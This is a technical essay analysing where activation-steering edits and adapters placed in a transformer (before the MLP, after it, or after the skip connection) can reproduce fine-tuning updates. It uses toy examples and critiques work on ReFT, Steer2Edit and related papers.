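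She measured the result with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

$$\Delta\mathrm{KL} = \mathrm{KL}(\text{steered} \,\|\, \text{fine-tuned}) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{fine-tuned}).$$

A negative value means that the edit brought the model's predictions closer to those of the fine-tuned model. Adila computed this value for the first five tokens of the answer. The second token (the letter) and the fourth (the name of the chosen candidate) matter most, because the format nearly fixes the others.

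In Llama, edits at many layers brought these two tokens closer to the fine-tuned predictions, and edits at the middle layers worked best. In Gemma, edits had hardly any effect after layer 0. When she moved the edit to the MLP's output, it had an effect in Gemma again, most clearly on the same two tokens and in the middle layers. She concluded that the bottleneck is somewhere inside the MLP.

She first suspected the activation function. Llama uses SiLU and Gemma uses GELU, a similar curve that flattens more sharply for negative inputs. In the first-order formula, the factors $\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u$ and $\phi(a_g)$ control how much of an edit gets through, so a flatter curve could block it. But when she plotted these factors for both models, their magnitudes were comparable. She leaves the cause open. Candidates include normalisation and the structure of the weight matrices, and she says the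 evidence comes from a fairly limited set of experiments.

The bottleneck may not be inside the MLP, because the two edits differed in content as well as location. Only the oracle at the MLP's output includes the effect of fine-tuning that layer's MLP weights. If Gemma learned the task mostly through its MLP weights, replacing the attention output would achieve little even if the MLP passed every edit on perfectly. The skip connection is another reason for doubt, since it would carry an attention-output edit to the block's output even if the MLP did not pass it on.

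Gemma's extra normalisation could still play a part, though this explanation is untested. The normalisation acts on $q = W_d m$ with trained scales $s$, so the first-order response to a branch-only edit becomes

$$\Delta y \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert q \rVert}\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\left(I - \frac{q\,q^\top}{\lVert q \rVert^2}\right)A(h)\,\delta h.$$

If $q$ is long compared with $\sqrt{d}$, this step shrinks the effect of the edit, and it always removes the part that points along $q$. Goldwaser and colleagues prove a related limit for fixed scales: the MLP's contribution can never change by more than $2\sqrt{d}$ times the largest entry of $s$ in absolute value, whatever happens earlier in the MLP. Llama has no such step. In a model that has one, an edit added after the step would avoid both the shrinking and the removal, which would fit the recovery at the MLP's output. But if $q$ is short,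 the step enlarges the effect, so this explanation depends on the length of $q$, which would have to be measured.

A cleaner experiment would add the same vector to Gemma at three points: the MLP's input, the output of $W_d$ before the extra normalisation, and the block's sum after it. If the vector had little effect at the first two points but a strong effect at the third, the normalisation would be the likely cause. If it already worked at the second point, the cause would be earlier in the MLP. If it worked equally well at all three, the difference in Adila's results would have come from the content of the oracles.

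## What can an edit to the MLP's output reproduce?

An edit at the MLP's output comes after all three weight matrices, so nothing inside the MLP can weaken or block it. Let $y = W_d m$ be the original MLP's output on an input $h$, and let $y_{\text{FT}}$ be the fine-tuned MLP's output on the same $h$. The oracle at this point is

$$\delta y_{\text{oracle}} = y_{\text{FT}} - y = \delta W_d\,m + W_d\,\delta m + \delta W_d\,\delta m,$$

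where $\delta m$ is the full change in the hidden vector and not its first-order approximation. Adding it turns $y$ into $y_{\text{FT}}$ exactly, for updates of any size to any of the three matrices. Adila and Cooper use this to argue that the MLP's output is a much better place than its input for matching updates to the MLP.

The match assumes that the block's input is the same in both models. If fine-tuning changed only the MLPs, an exact edit in each block gives the next block the same input as in the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning also changed attention, the formula still accounts for the MLP update but not for the change in attention.

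Computing the oracle requires the fine-tuned weights. A trained post-MLP adapter has to compute the edit from $y$ alone, which is a serious restriction.

### Linear adapters and the down projection

Suppose the adapter is a fixed matrix $A$, so that $\delta y = Ay$. Then

$$y + Ay = (I + A)W_d\,m = (W_d + AW_d)\,m.$$

The edited MLP computes the same function as an MLP with $\delta W_d = AW_d$ and no change to $W_g$ or $W_u$. This holds for every input and any size of $A$, so an engineer could merge the adapter into the down projection after training. In Gemma, the adapter would have to act on the output of $W_d$ before the extra normalisation, because that step rescales each token differently.

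If $A$ has low rank and factors as $A = UD$, the update is $U(DW_d)$. This is LoRA on the down projection, with each row of the input matrix $DW_d$ restricted to linear combinations of the rows of $W_d$.

The same restriction decides which weight updates a linear adapter can copy. The equation $AW_d = \delta W_d$ has a solution only if every row of $\delta W_d$ lies in the row space of $W_d$, the set of all combinations of its rows. With the sizes used so far, that space has at most 2,048 dimensions, while the rows of $\delta W_d$ have 8,192 entries and can point anywhere. The closest a linear adapter can get is $A = \delta W_d W_d^+$, where $W_d^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_d$ (a stand-in for the inverse that a non-square matrix lacks). It leaves the remainder

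$$\delta W_d\,(I - W_d^+ W_d).$$

For an update whose rows point in random directions, the remainder contains three quarters of the update's squared size on average.

An adapter that receives only the MLP's output $y$ cannot reproduce some updates to $W_d$. Suppose an MLP has two hidden units and one output, with $W_d = (1, -1)$. The hidden vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ both give $y = 0$. If fine-tuning adds $(0.1, 0.1)$ to $W_d$, the outputs become 0.2 and 0.4, because the output now also depends on the sum of the hidden units. The adapter receives zero in both cases, so it cannot produce two different outputs.

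### Only the activations that occur matter

The remainder treats all 8,192 directions as equally important, but a model computes $m$ from the 2,048 numbers of $h$, and real text produces only some of the possible values. The practical question is how well $A$ does on the hidden vectors $m_1, \dots, m_n$ that actually occur. Let $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i m_i^\top$. If $W_d C W_d^\top$ is invertible, the matrix that minimises the total squared error $\sum_i \lVert Ay_i - \delta W_d\,m_i \rVert^2$ is

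$$A = \delta W_d\,C W_d^\top (W_d C W_d^\top)^{-1}.$$

When $C$ is the identity, so that the hidden units are uncorrelated and equally active, this is $\delta W_d W_d^+$ again. When the hidden units are correlated, the adapter can do better. In the two-unit MLP, suppose the second unit always has half the value of the first, so $m = (2t, t)$. Then $y = t$ and the update changes the output by $0.3t$. The adapter $A = 0.3$ reproduces this change exactly, although in general no linear adapter could copy the same update at all.

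A good fit on a small sample is weak evidence, however. If the sample has fewer than 2,048 tokens and their outputs are linearly independent, every set of changes, even a random one, has an $A$ that fits it exactly. The test has to use tokens left out of the fit.

The same least-squares method can fit the whole oracle, including the effects of $\delta W_g$ and $\delta W_u$. Adila and Cooper tried a version of this, apparently at the block's output, by replacing the oracle with the best linear map from the hidden state to the oracle edit. The linear version did about as well as ReFT or slightly worse, measured by the KL divergence between its predictions and the fine-tuned model's. They also found that the oracle vectors lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, but they warn that this doesn't make the map from hidden state to edit linear.

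Part of the gap may come from the fitting method rather than linearity. Least squares penalizes errors equally in every direction of the vector, including directions that hardly affect the next token. ReFT trains on the task itself, so it doesn't have to fit those directions.

### What the MLP's output leaves out

In the running example, $W_{\text{out}}$ is the identity, so its row space includes everything and Update A leaves no remainder. The adapter

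$$\delta y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.1\,y_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

reproduces it for every input, since $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$. Before the MLP, the same job took a nonlinear adapter with two hidden units.

Update B is harder to reproduce with an edit to the MLP's output. It adds a tenth of $h_1$ before the ReLU, but the ReLU sets negative values of $h_1$ to zero, so they can't be recovered from its output. The table gives the change each update makes to the second coordinate of the MLP's output.

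| Input $h$ | Output $y$ | Change from Update A | Change from Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $(1, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0.1 | 0 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0 | −0.1 |
| $(-2, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0 | −0.2 |

A nonlinear adapter could match the weight update on the first two inputs by adding $0.1y_1$ only where $y_2$ is positive. No adapter can match it on both of the last two, because the adapter receives $(0, 1)$ each time and has to return the same edit. The best compromise, −0.15, is wrong by 0.05 on each.

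An adapter with no limit on its complexity can reproduce an update on a set of inputs if and only if any two of those inputs with the same $y$ need the same change.

Moving the edit from one side of the MLP to the other therefore reverses which of the two updates it can reproduce. A linear adapter on the MLP's input reproduces Update B exactly, which no adapter on the MLP's output can do. Adila and colleagues stress the updates that only a post-MLP edit can match, but if adapters read only the vector they edit, there are also updates that only a pre-MLP adapter can match.

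The adapter's input, rather than the location of its edit, prevents it from reproducing Update B. An adapter that took $h$ as its input and added its result to the MLP's output could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + 0.1h_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ with two hidden units and match the update for every input. He and colleagues call this arrangement parallel.

This example is a toy, and a real GLU may lose much less information. ReLU sends every negative number to zero, but SiLU and GELU don't. The input and output of a real MLP both have 2,048 numbers, and wherever the Jacobian $A(h)$ is invertible, slightly different inputs near $h$ give different outputs. Inputs that are far apart could still give the same $y$, since even a single SiLU unit returns about −0.033 for both −5 and −0.07. But for a whole MLP, the differences across 8,192 hidden units would have to cancel exactly in $W_d$, which should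 be rare.

If $y$ determines $h$, it also determines $m$, and a nonlinear adapter could in principle recover even the parts of $m$ that $W_d$ maps to zero. A more realistic problem is that two very different inputs may give almost the same $y$. The adapter can then separate them only by responding strongly to tiny differences in $y$, and a small adapter can do this in at most a few directions.

Adila and colleagues give an extreme case, in which $W_d = 0$. The MLP's output is then zero for every input, so any adapter that takes only this output as input can add only a fixed vector. No trained model looks like this, and the case doesn't show how much useful information is missing from $y$ in a normal MLP. One could estimate that by training two large networks to predict the oracle edit, one from $y$ and one from $h$, and comparing their errors on new text.

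### ReFT at the MLP's output

Adila and Cooper apply the same algebra to ReFT. With $y$ as the input, its formula gives the change

$$\Delta y = R^\top(Wy + b - Ry) = \underbrace{R^\top(W - R)\,W_d}_{\delta W_d^{\text{eff}}}\,m + R^\top b.$$

This is the linear case with $A = R^\top(W - R)$, plus a constant vector $R^\top b$. They conclude that ReFT can imitate an update to $W_d$ only within the $r$-dimensional subspace spanned by the rows of $R$, which limits the output directions it can change. They don't mention a second limit, which applies to any linear adapter that reads $y$: the rows of $\delta W_d^{\text{eff}}$ must also lie in the row space of $W_d$.

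Update A fits within both limits. With $r = 1$, $R = (0, 1)$, $W = (0.1, 1)$ and $b = 0$, ReFT replaces the second coordinate, $y_2$, with $y_2 + 0.1y_1$.

Requiring the rows of $R$ to be orthonormal doesn't limit which functions ReFT can express. Any matrix $UD$ of rank $r$ or less can be written as $R^\top V$ with orthonormal rows in $R$, and choosing $W = V + R$ makes ReFT compute it. Adila and colleagues describe their bottleneck adapter as more flexible because it drops such constraints. Its nonlinear version can compute functions that ReFT can't, but ReFT can compute any function that the linear version, which has no bias, can. Dropping the constraint may still change which solution training reaches.

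Adila and Cooper argue that ReFT can imitate updates to $W_g$ and $W_u$ only if the shift those updates cause is roughly a linear function of $y$, which depends on how close the map from $h$ to $y$ is to linear. This condition is sensible, but they rely on the term $R^\top b$ to produce the shift, and that term is the same for every token, so it can supply only an average shift. The part that varies from token to token has to come from $Ay$, and the same $A$ must also account for the update to $W_d$. So $Ay + R^\top b$ has to approximate the sum of the gate, up and down terms for every token that occurs.

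In the running example, the MLP is exactly linear as long as both coordinates of $h$ are positive, and the adapter that reproduces Update A also reproduces Update B. This fails at $(1, -1)$, where the ReLU sets the second unit to zero. A linear adapter would therefore suit a task whose tokens all keep the MLP in one nearly linear region, but a task that spans many regions would need a different $A$ for each.

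All of this describes a ReFT-style adapter at the MLP's output. ReFT itself normally edits the block's output, as its definition implies and a code example in *ReFT* confirms with the location "block_output". Adila and colleagues (2026) also place ReFT in the residual stream and say this location was chosen empirically. The blog post's algebra is still correct for the location it assumes.

Standard ReFT also edits only selected prompt tokens, whereas a change to $W_d$ affects every token, including those the model generates. Even if applied at the MLP's output, a ReFT edit would match the effect of $\delta W_d^{\text{eff}}$ only at the selected tokens, so an engineer couldn't merge it into the weights.

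### From an output change back to a weight update

Going from an edit to a weight update is easier here than at the MLP's input, because $W_d$ is the last step. To change the output by $\delta y$ at a token with hidden vector $m$, it is enough to set

$$\delta W_d = \frac{\delta y\,m^\top}{\lVert m \rVert^2}.$$

This is the same rank-one identity used to patch the input matrices, applied to the down projection. As with those patches, the update also affects other tokens. If another token's hidden vector has the same length as $m$ and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it, that token gets half the change, whether or not its output should change.

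One update can also make the desired changes for many tokens. If the columns of $M$ are the tokens' hidden vectors and the columns of $\Delta Y$ are the desired changes, then $\delta W_d = \Delta Y M^+$ makes every change exactly, provided the hidden vectors are linearly independent. With 8,192 hidden units, this can work for up to 8,192 tokens, four times the limit for a linear adapter that reads $y$. The limit is higher because the update can use the parts of $m$ that $W_d$ maps to zero.

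Someone with a steering vector usually wants a lasting change in behaviour, which is a looser goal than reproducing a particular vector at each token. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn steering vectors into weight edits for this purpose, without any training. They collect responses that show a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, and responses that don't. For each attention sublayer and each MLP, they average the output over each group, before the skip connection is added. The difference between the two averages, $v$, is the steering vector for that sublayer.

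They then edit the matrices that write into the sublayer's output. In attention, they treat each head's output projection as a separate component. In the MLP, each component is one column of $W_d$, which belongs to one hidden unit. Component $i$, with weights $W_i$, gets the rank-one edit

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^\top,$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. Their derivation has a step for each of the three factors:

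1. The edit should change the component's output only along $v$, which forces the output direction to be $\hat v$.
2. The edit should be strongest on the inputs where the component already writes most strongly along $v$. Maximising the correlation between the two gives $\hat k_i = W_i^\top v / \lVert W_i^\top v \rVert$.
3. The size of the edit depends on $g_i$, the cosine between $v$ and the component's output on its average input. A penalty on the size and number of edits leads to

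$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1 - \alpha)}.$$

The constants $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control the total amount of editing and how many components are edited. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, a component with $g_i = 0.1$ falls below the threshold of 0.16 and is unchanged, while one with $g_i = 0.3$ gets $\lambda_i = 3.5$.

Substituting $\hat k_i$ shows how this relates to a linear edit at the output:

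$$\Delta W_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert W_i^\top \hat v \rVert}\,\hat v \hat v^\top W_i.$$

This has the form $AW_i$, so each edit simply rescales what the component already writes along $v$. For a single column of $W_d$ the input is one number, so $\hat k_i$ is just a plus or minus sign, and the correlation argument in the second step has nothing to choose between. After the signs cancel, the edits to one MLP add up to

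$$\Delta W_d = \hat v\,q^\top, \qquad q_j = \mathrm{sign}(\mu_j)\,|\lambda_j|,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average activation of hidden unit $j$. The edited MLP therefore adds $\hat v$ multiplied by $q^\top m$. On average this pushes the output towards $v$, as ordinary steering does, but the strength now varies with the token. Because the threshold sets many entries of $q$ to zero, $q$ will not normally lie in the row space of $W_d$, and a linear adapter that reads only $y$ could not reproduce the edit.

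The theorems show that the edit is optimal for the goals Sun and colleagues chose, but those goals don't include reproducing the steering vector's effect. A fixed steering vector adds the same amount at every token, so the edit would match it only if $q^\top m$ were constant across tokens.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the method could make models refuse harmful requests despite adversarial prompts, prefer true answers to plausible false ones, and reach answers with shorter reasoning. They used two models for each behaviour. At matched performance on unrelated tasks, or matched accuracy for reasoning, they report average improvements over the strongest steering baseline of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening reasoning. One baseline, which adds a single vector at one layer, came close to the method on safety in Mistral-7B but not on the other behaviours.

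Only the reasoning result is very informative about MLP updates, because the best edits for safety and truthfulness mostly changed a small number of attention heads. Shorter reasoning came mainly from many small edits to MLP units across many layers. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Sun and colleagues left attention unedited because changing it had too little effect. The two baselines that steer at a single layer hardly shortened the reasoning, perhaps because they act in only one place. The most direct comparison is with a third baseline, RepEngineering, which adds the same steering vectors at the same sublayer outputs in every layer. The weight edits beat it too, although they had three settings to tune and RepEngineering had one.

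## Does editing after the skip connection reproduce more?

An adapter at the MLP's output receives only $y$, so it can't respond to anything that $y$ leaves out. If we move the adapter past the skip connection, it receives the block's output $z = x' + y$, which also contains the residual stream after attention, $x'$. Adila and colleagues call this point "highly expressive" in their ICML abstract, and Adila calls it the "most expressive" of the three in a later blog post, *pre MLP steering*.

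According to *MetaSteer* (2026), the residual stream is the most common place for steering because it is accessible throughout the forward pass and carries information between all parts of the model. The drawback is that an edit there can affect many later computations at once. Adila and colleagues add a theoretical argument to the practical reasons for steering in the residual stream.

### The argument for the post-block point

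Adila and Cooper start from the block equation, in which the block's output is the sum of $x'$ and the MLP's output $y$. Editing $y$ does not change $x'$, which they describe as "half of the block output". Fine-tuning usually updates attention too, which changes $x'$, so even an edit that perfectly matched the fine-tuned MLP would miss part of the change in the block's output. A post-block edit acts on the whole sum.

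To estimate how much a post-MLP edit misses, the researchers measured the average length of $y$ relative to $z$ in a small Llama 3.2 model on Winogrande. The ratio was about 40% to 70%, depending on the layer. They conclude that post-MLP steering covers at most about 70% of what fine-tuning changes in a block.

Adila and colleagues also compare the adapters' inputs. In their extreme case of $W_d = 0$, a post-MLP adapter can only produce a fixed vector, but a post-block adapter still receives $x'$, so its edit can vary with the token. They say post-block steering is "strictly more expressive" in any situation like this one.

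The first two arguments are about where the edit acts, and the third is about what the adapter reads. Only the third is sound, and it gives the post-block point a more limited advantage than "most" suggests.

### The same vector on either side of the skip connection

Adding a given vector before or after the skip connection changes the block's output by the same amount, because addition is associative. Later blocks receive only that output, so the fact that a post-MLP edit leaves $x'$ unchanged does not affect the rest of the model. If fine-tuning changed $x'$ by some amount, adding that amount to $y$ corrects the block's output just as well.

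Adila and Cooper's post-MLP oracle omits the change in attention because they define it as $y_{\text{FT}} - y$. Adding $z_{\text{FT}} - z$ at the same place would reproduce the fine-tuned block output exactly.

In practice, an edit can also read from one place in the model and write to another. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, SmolVLA, the usual way of editing a layer's output has no effect because the model's code bypasses it. For one set of steering experiments, the researchers therefore read the residual stream after attention, added the MLP's output to it, and wrote the edit into the MLP's output. This edit reads $z$ and has the same effect as a post-block edit, although it enters before the skip connection.

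The location of an edit matters when the edit replaces a vector instead of adding to it. Setting $y$ to zero leaves $x'$ in the stream, but setting $z$ to zero removes $x'$ too. According to the same paper, its experiments on replacing or zeroing layers affected only the MLP's contribution in SmolVLA, but the whole layer output in other models.

Normalisation can also make the location of an edit matter. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that blocks add their outputs directly to the stream in pre-norm models, which normalise the input to each sublayer, but not in post-norm models. Gemma applies an extra normalisation to the MLP output $q = W_d m$ before adding it to the stream. Suppose $q = (2, 0)$ and the trained scales are 1. Adding $(1, 0)$ to $q$ gives $(3, 0)$, which the model rescales to the same vector as before, so the edit has no effect.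 Adding $(1, 0)$ after the normalisation changes the block's output by the full $(1, 0)$.

Adila and colleagues' experiments include Gemma 3 1B. If a post-MLP method edits Gemma before the extra normalisation, it differs from post-block steering in both where the vector is added and the adapter's input.

### What the 40–70% figure measures

The change that fine-tuning makes to a block's output has two parts:

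$$z_{\text{FT}} - z = (x'_{\text{FT}} - x') + (y_{\text{FT}} - y).$$

To find the MLP's share of the change, we would have to compare these differences, which requires both models. The 40–70% number instead compares the lengths of $y$ and $z$. The paper's text correctly describes it as a share of the block output's magnitude, but the figure caption and the blog post present it as a limit on how much of the fine-tuning change an edit can cover.

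In the running example, the MLP accounts for all of the change that Update A makes to the block's output, although the MLP's own output is only about 45% as long as the block's. At $h = (1, -1)$, the MLP outputs $(1, 0)$ and the block outputs $(2, -1)$, so the ratio of their lengths is $1/\sqrt{5}$. Update A changes both outputs by $(0, 0.1)$.

This holds for any update to a single MLP. If fine-tuning changes only this block's MLP and the block receives the same input, attention produces the same output, so $x'_{\text{FT}} = x'$. All of the change then comes through $y$, even if $y$ is tiny compared with the skip term.

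The ratio isn't strictly a share of the output either, because the lengths of two vectors don't add up to the length of their sum. Suppose $y$ is half as long as $x'$. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, $y$ is 38% as long as $z$. If the cosine is $-0.5$, so that the MLP partly cancels the stream, $y$ is 58% as long as $z$ and $x'$ is 115% as long.

Both cases occur in real models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured sublayer contributions to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half of the model tended to point against the stream, erasing part of it, while those in the second half tended to reinforce it. The contributions also shrank sharply relative to the stream around the middle and grew again only in the last few layers. A low ratio of $y$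 to $z$ can therefore reflect a residual stream with a large norm or the angle between the vectors, and neither shows how fine-tuning divided its changes between attention and the MLP.

### When fine-tuning changes attention

The case for the post-block point is stronger when fine-tuning changes attention. Suppose exact edits in the earlier blocks give this block the same input $x$ as in the fine-tuned model. Let $a$ be the output of attention, so that $x' = x + a$, and let fine-tuning replace attention's output matrix $W_o$ with $(I + K)W_o$. Attention's output then changes by $Ka$, which in turn changes the MLP's output.

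A post-MLP adapter has a disadvantage here. Normalisation removes the length of $x'$ before the MLP, so doubling both $x$ and $a$ doubles the required change $Ka$ but leaves $y$ the same. An adapter that reads $y$ therefore receives the same input in both cases. $z$ differs between them, because the skip connection carries $x'$ at its full length.

Adila and colleagues say that post-block steering can cover attention updates "more directly", which is a fair description. It still doesn't make the job easy. If the adapter applies $K$ to what it reads, it gets

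$$Kz = Kx + Ka + Ky,$$

which has two unwanted terms. How well another matrix could isolate $Ka$ depends on how different $x$, $a$ and $y$ are across the tokens in the data.

When only the MLP is updated, the change $y_{\text{FT}} - y$ depends only on the normalised input $h$ and not on the length of $x'$, so reading $z$ no longer has this advantage.

### Two families of linear adapter

Every linear adapter at either point is a special case of

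$$\delta = Bx' + Cy.$$

A post-MLP adapter has $B = 0$, while a post-block adapter has $B = C$ because it receives only the sum and must treat both terms alike. The two families share only the zero edit, so neither contains the other. However, an adapter from one family may give the same edits as an adapter from the other on a particular set of tokens. Adila and colleagues ask when a post-block adapter can match a post-MLP adapter in this way.

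They first prove an exact result. Let $S$ be the span of the skip terms in the data (all the vectors that linear combinations of them can produce), and let $M$ be the span of the MLP outputs. Suppose that $S$ and $M$ share only the zero vector. Then there is a matrix $P$ that sends every vector in $S$ to zero and leaves every vector in $M$ unchanged. To construct it, take a basis of $S$ and a basis of $M$. Together they are linearly independent, so we can choose freely what $P$ does to each basis vector. For a post-MLP adapter $A_p$, the post-block adapter $A_pP$ then gives

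$$A_pP(x' + y) = A_pPx' + A_pPy = 0 + A_py.$$

The copy is exact for every token in the data, and its rank is no higher than that of $A_p$. (The blog post defines its projection the other way round, so that it keeps the skip term, and its formula would then apply the adapter to the wrong vector.)

The copy may be impractical even when the condition holds. If $S$ contains the multiples of $(1, 0)$ and $M$ the multiples of $(1, 0.01)$, then $P$ has to send $(0, 1)$ to $(100, 1)$. An adapter built from $P$ would magnify small errors about a hundredfold. Adila and colleagues similarly remark that, in a related example, separating the two terms would take matrices with very large entries.

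In real models the condition almost certainly fails. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports the singular values of activations, which measure how strongly the activations vary along each principal direction. For both MLP outputs and the residual stream, 100% of the singular values were above 1% of the largest. Both sets of vectors therefore span the whole space, so their spans overlap completely. For attention outputs the figure was 74.7%, but the skip connection also carries the outputs of all earlier blocks. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is strong and that full-rank data are much more common.

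The extreme case of $W_d = 0$ is unrealistic for a similar reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that both MLP weight matrices it examined had full rank.

### The error when the subspaces overlap

Theorem 3.1 in the paper gives the error of the best copy when an exact one is impossible. Take $n$ tokens and put their skip terms in the columns of a matrix $X'$, their MLP outputs in $Y$, and their block outputs in $Z = X' + Y$. (The paper uses $X$ for the MLP outputs and $Y$ for the skip terms.) Let $T = A_pY$ contain the edits that we want to copy. The smallest relative squared error that any linear post-block adapter $A$ can achieve is

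$$\min_A \frac{\lVert AZ - T \rVert_F^2}{\lVert T \rVert_F^2} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\,\sin^2\theta_i.$$

Each row of $Z$ lists the values of one coordinate across all $n$ tokens, so it is a pattern over tokens. Each row of $AZ$ is a weighted sum of these patterns. A linear adapter can therefore produce only patterns in the row space of $Z$.

The singular value decomposition writes $T$ as a sum of simple pieces, $T = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Piece $i$ adds the direction $u_i$ to the tokens in amounts given by the pattern $v_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. The patterns $v_i$, called the right singular vectors of $T$, have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, as are the directions $u_i$. The angle between $v_i$ and the closest pattern in the row space of $Z$ is $\theta_i$.

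The proof is a least-squares argument. The best adapter produces the projection of each $v_i$ onto the row space of $Z$. Each $v_i$ has length 1 and makes an angle $\theta_i$ with that space, so the projection leaves a remainder of length $\sin\theta_i$. Because the $u_i$ are perpendicular, the total squared error is the sum of the squared remainders, each multiplied by $\sigma_i^2$. Dividing by $\lVert T \rVert_F^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ gives the theorem. For an adapter of rank 8, at most eight of the $\sigma_i$ are nonzero, so the error is a weighted average of at most eight values of $\sin^2\theta_i$.

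Adila and colleagues call the $\theta_i$ principal angles, which is correct only in special cases. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to the pairs already chosen. This order does not depend on $\sigma_i$.

For example, suppose $T$ has patterns $v_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ with strengths 3 and 1, and the row space of $Z$ consists of all vectors of the form $(0, s, t)$. The principal angles are 0° and 90°, which would give an error of 10%. But the adapter can produce only the weak pattern $v_2$, so the true error is 90%. The proof uses the angle between each $v_i$ and the row space, which gives the right answer.

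The error is always zero if there are no more tokens than dimensions and the block outputs are linearly independent. The rows of $Z$ then span every possible pattern over the $n$ tokens, so every $\theta_i$ is zero. Measuring the angles usefully therefore requires many more tokens than dimensions.

Adila and colleagues expect the error to be small if the MLP roughly preserves which tokens are similar to one another, and they conclude that using the post-block point makes sense. However, they don't report the angles for any real model.

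### Copying Update A from the block's output

A linear post-MLP adapter reproduces Update A exactly by adding $0.1y_1$ to the second coordinate. A linear post-block adapter can't reproduce it on the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The second coordinate of the block's output is zero for both inputs, so the adapter can only add $cz_1$ to it, for some number $c$.

| Input $h$ | MLP output $y$ | Block output $z$ | Change from Update A | Best linear post-block edit |
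|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| $(-1, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 | −0.04 |

The squared error, $(2c - 0.1)^2 + c^2$, is smallest at $c = 0.04$, where it equals 0.002, or 20% of the total squared change of 0.01.

The theorem gives the same figure. The row space of $Z$ consists of the multiples of $(2, -1)$, and the target pattern is $(1, 0)$. The angle $\theta$ between them satisfies $\cos^2\theta = 4/5$, so $\sin^2\theta = 1/5$.

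If we instead use a linear adapter that reads $y$ to copy a post-block adapter that adds $0.1z_1$, the error is again 20%, because the angle between the two patterns is the same. The example gives no reason to think either linear family is more expressive.

A nonlinear post-block adapter does much better. When $h_1$ is positive, $z_1 = 2h_1$, and otherwise $z_1 = h_1$. Adding

$$0.05\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$$

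to the second coordinate therefore reproduces Update A exactly, for every input and not only these two. This takes a bottleneck adapter with a single hidden unit. The block's output contained the necessary information, but a linear adapter couldn't extract it. (A linear adapter with a bias could fit these two inputs exactly, but not a third such as $(2, 0)$ as well.)

A larger skip term makes linear copying harder. If the inputs are $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, and a normalisation step reduces them to $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ before the MLP, the MLP's outputs are the same as before, but the block's outputs become $(4, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$. The best coefficient falls to 0.016 and the error rises to 36%. This agrees with Adila and colleagues' remark that the subspaces are unlikely to differ much when the skip term is relatively small.

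It also means that the 40–70% measurement may be evidence against linear post-block adapters. Suppose, as a simplification, that $x'$ and $y$ both average zero, are uncorrelated across tokens, and vary equally in every direction. The relative error of the best linear copy then equals the skip term's share of the variance of $z$. If $y$ has 70% of the length of $z$, the error is $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51%, and if it has 40%, the error is 84%. Real skip terms and MLP outputs are correlated, since the MLP computes $y$ from $x'$, so these figures are not estimates for Llama. But they show that a small MLP output is not a reason to read the sum if the update depends on $y$.

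### What the block's output reveals about Update B

The post-block point works better than the MLP's output for update B. No adapter at the MLP's output could reproduce this update, because two inputs that need different changes give the same $y$.

| Input $h$ | MLP output $y$ | Block output $z$ | Change from Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(-1, 2)$ | −0.1 |
| $(-2, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(-2, 2)$ | −0.2 |

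The skip connection restores the negative first coordinate that the ReLU removed. Adding $0.1z_1$ to the second coordinate gives the right change for both inputs.

In this example, $z$ determines $h$ through $h_i = z_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$. A flexible enough post-block adapter can therefore compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + 0.1h_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ and reproduce Update B for every input. This calculation nests one ReLU inside another, and a bottleneck adapter with a single ReLU layer can't match it exactly because each hidden unit bends the output along a full straight line, while Update B requires a bend along a line that changes direction at the origin.

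The block's output can also hide information that the MLP's output contains. Consider a one-dimensional block whose MLP computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h) = -h.$$

If the MLP outputs $y = -h$, it cancels the skip term, so $z = 0$ for every input. If fine-tuning changes the MLP's output to $-0.9h$, a post-MLP adapter can reproduce the update by adding $-0.1y$. A post-block adapter always receives zero, so it can add only a fixed vector and can't reproduce a change that varies with $h$. This is the reverse of the $W_d = 0$ example, so the post-block point isn't always at least as expressive as the post-MLP point, even with an unlimited nonlinear adapter.

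Exact cancellation is as unrealistic as $W_d = 0$, but Csordás and colleagues found a milder form of it, partial erasing, in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. They measured average angles, so we can't tell from their measurements whether two different tokens ever end up with nearly the same $z$.

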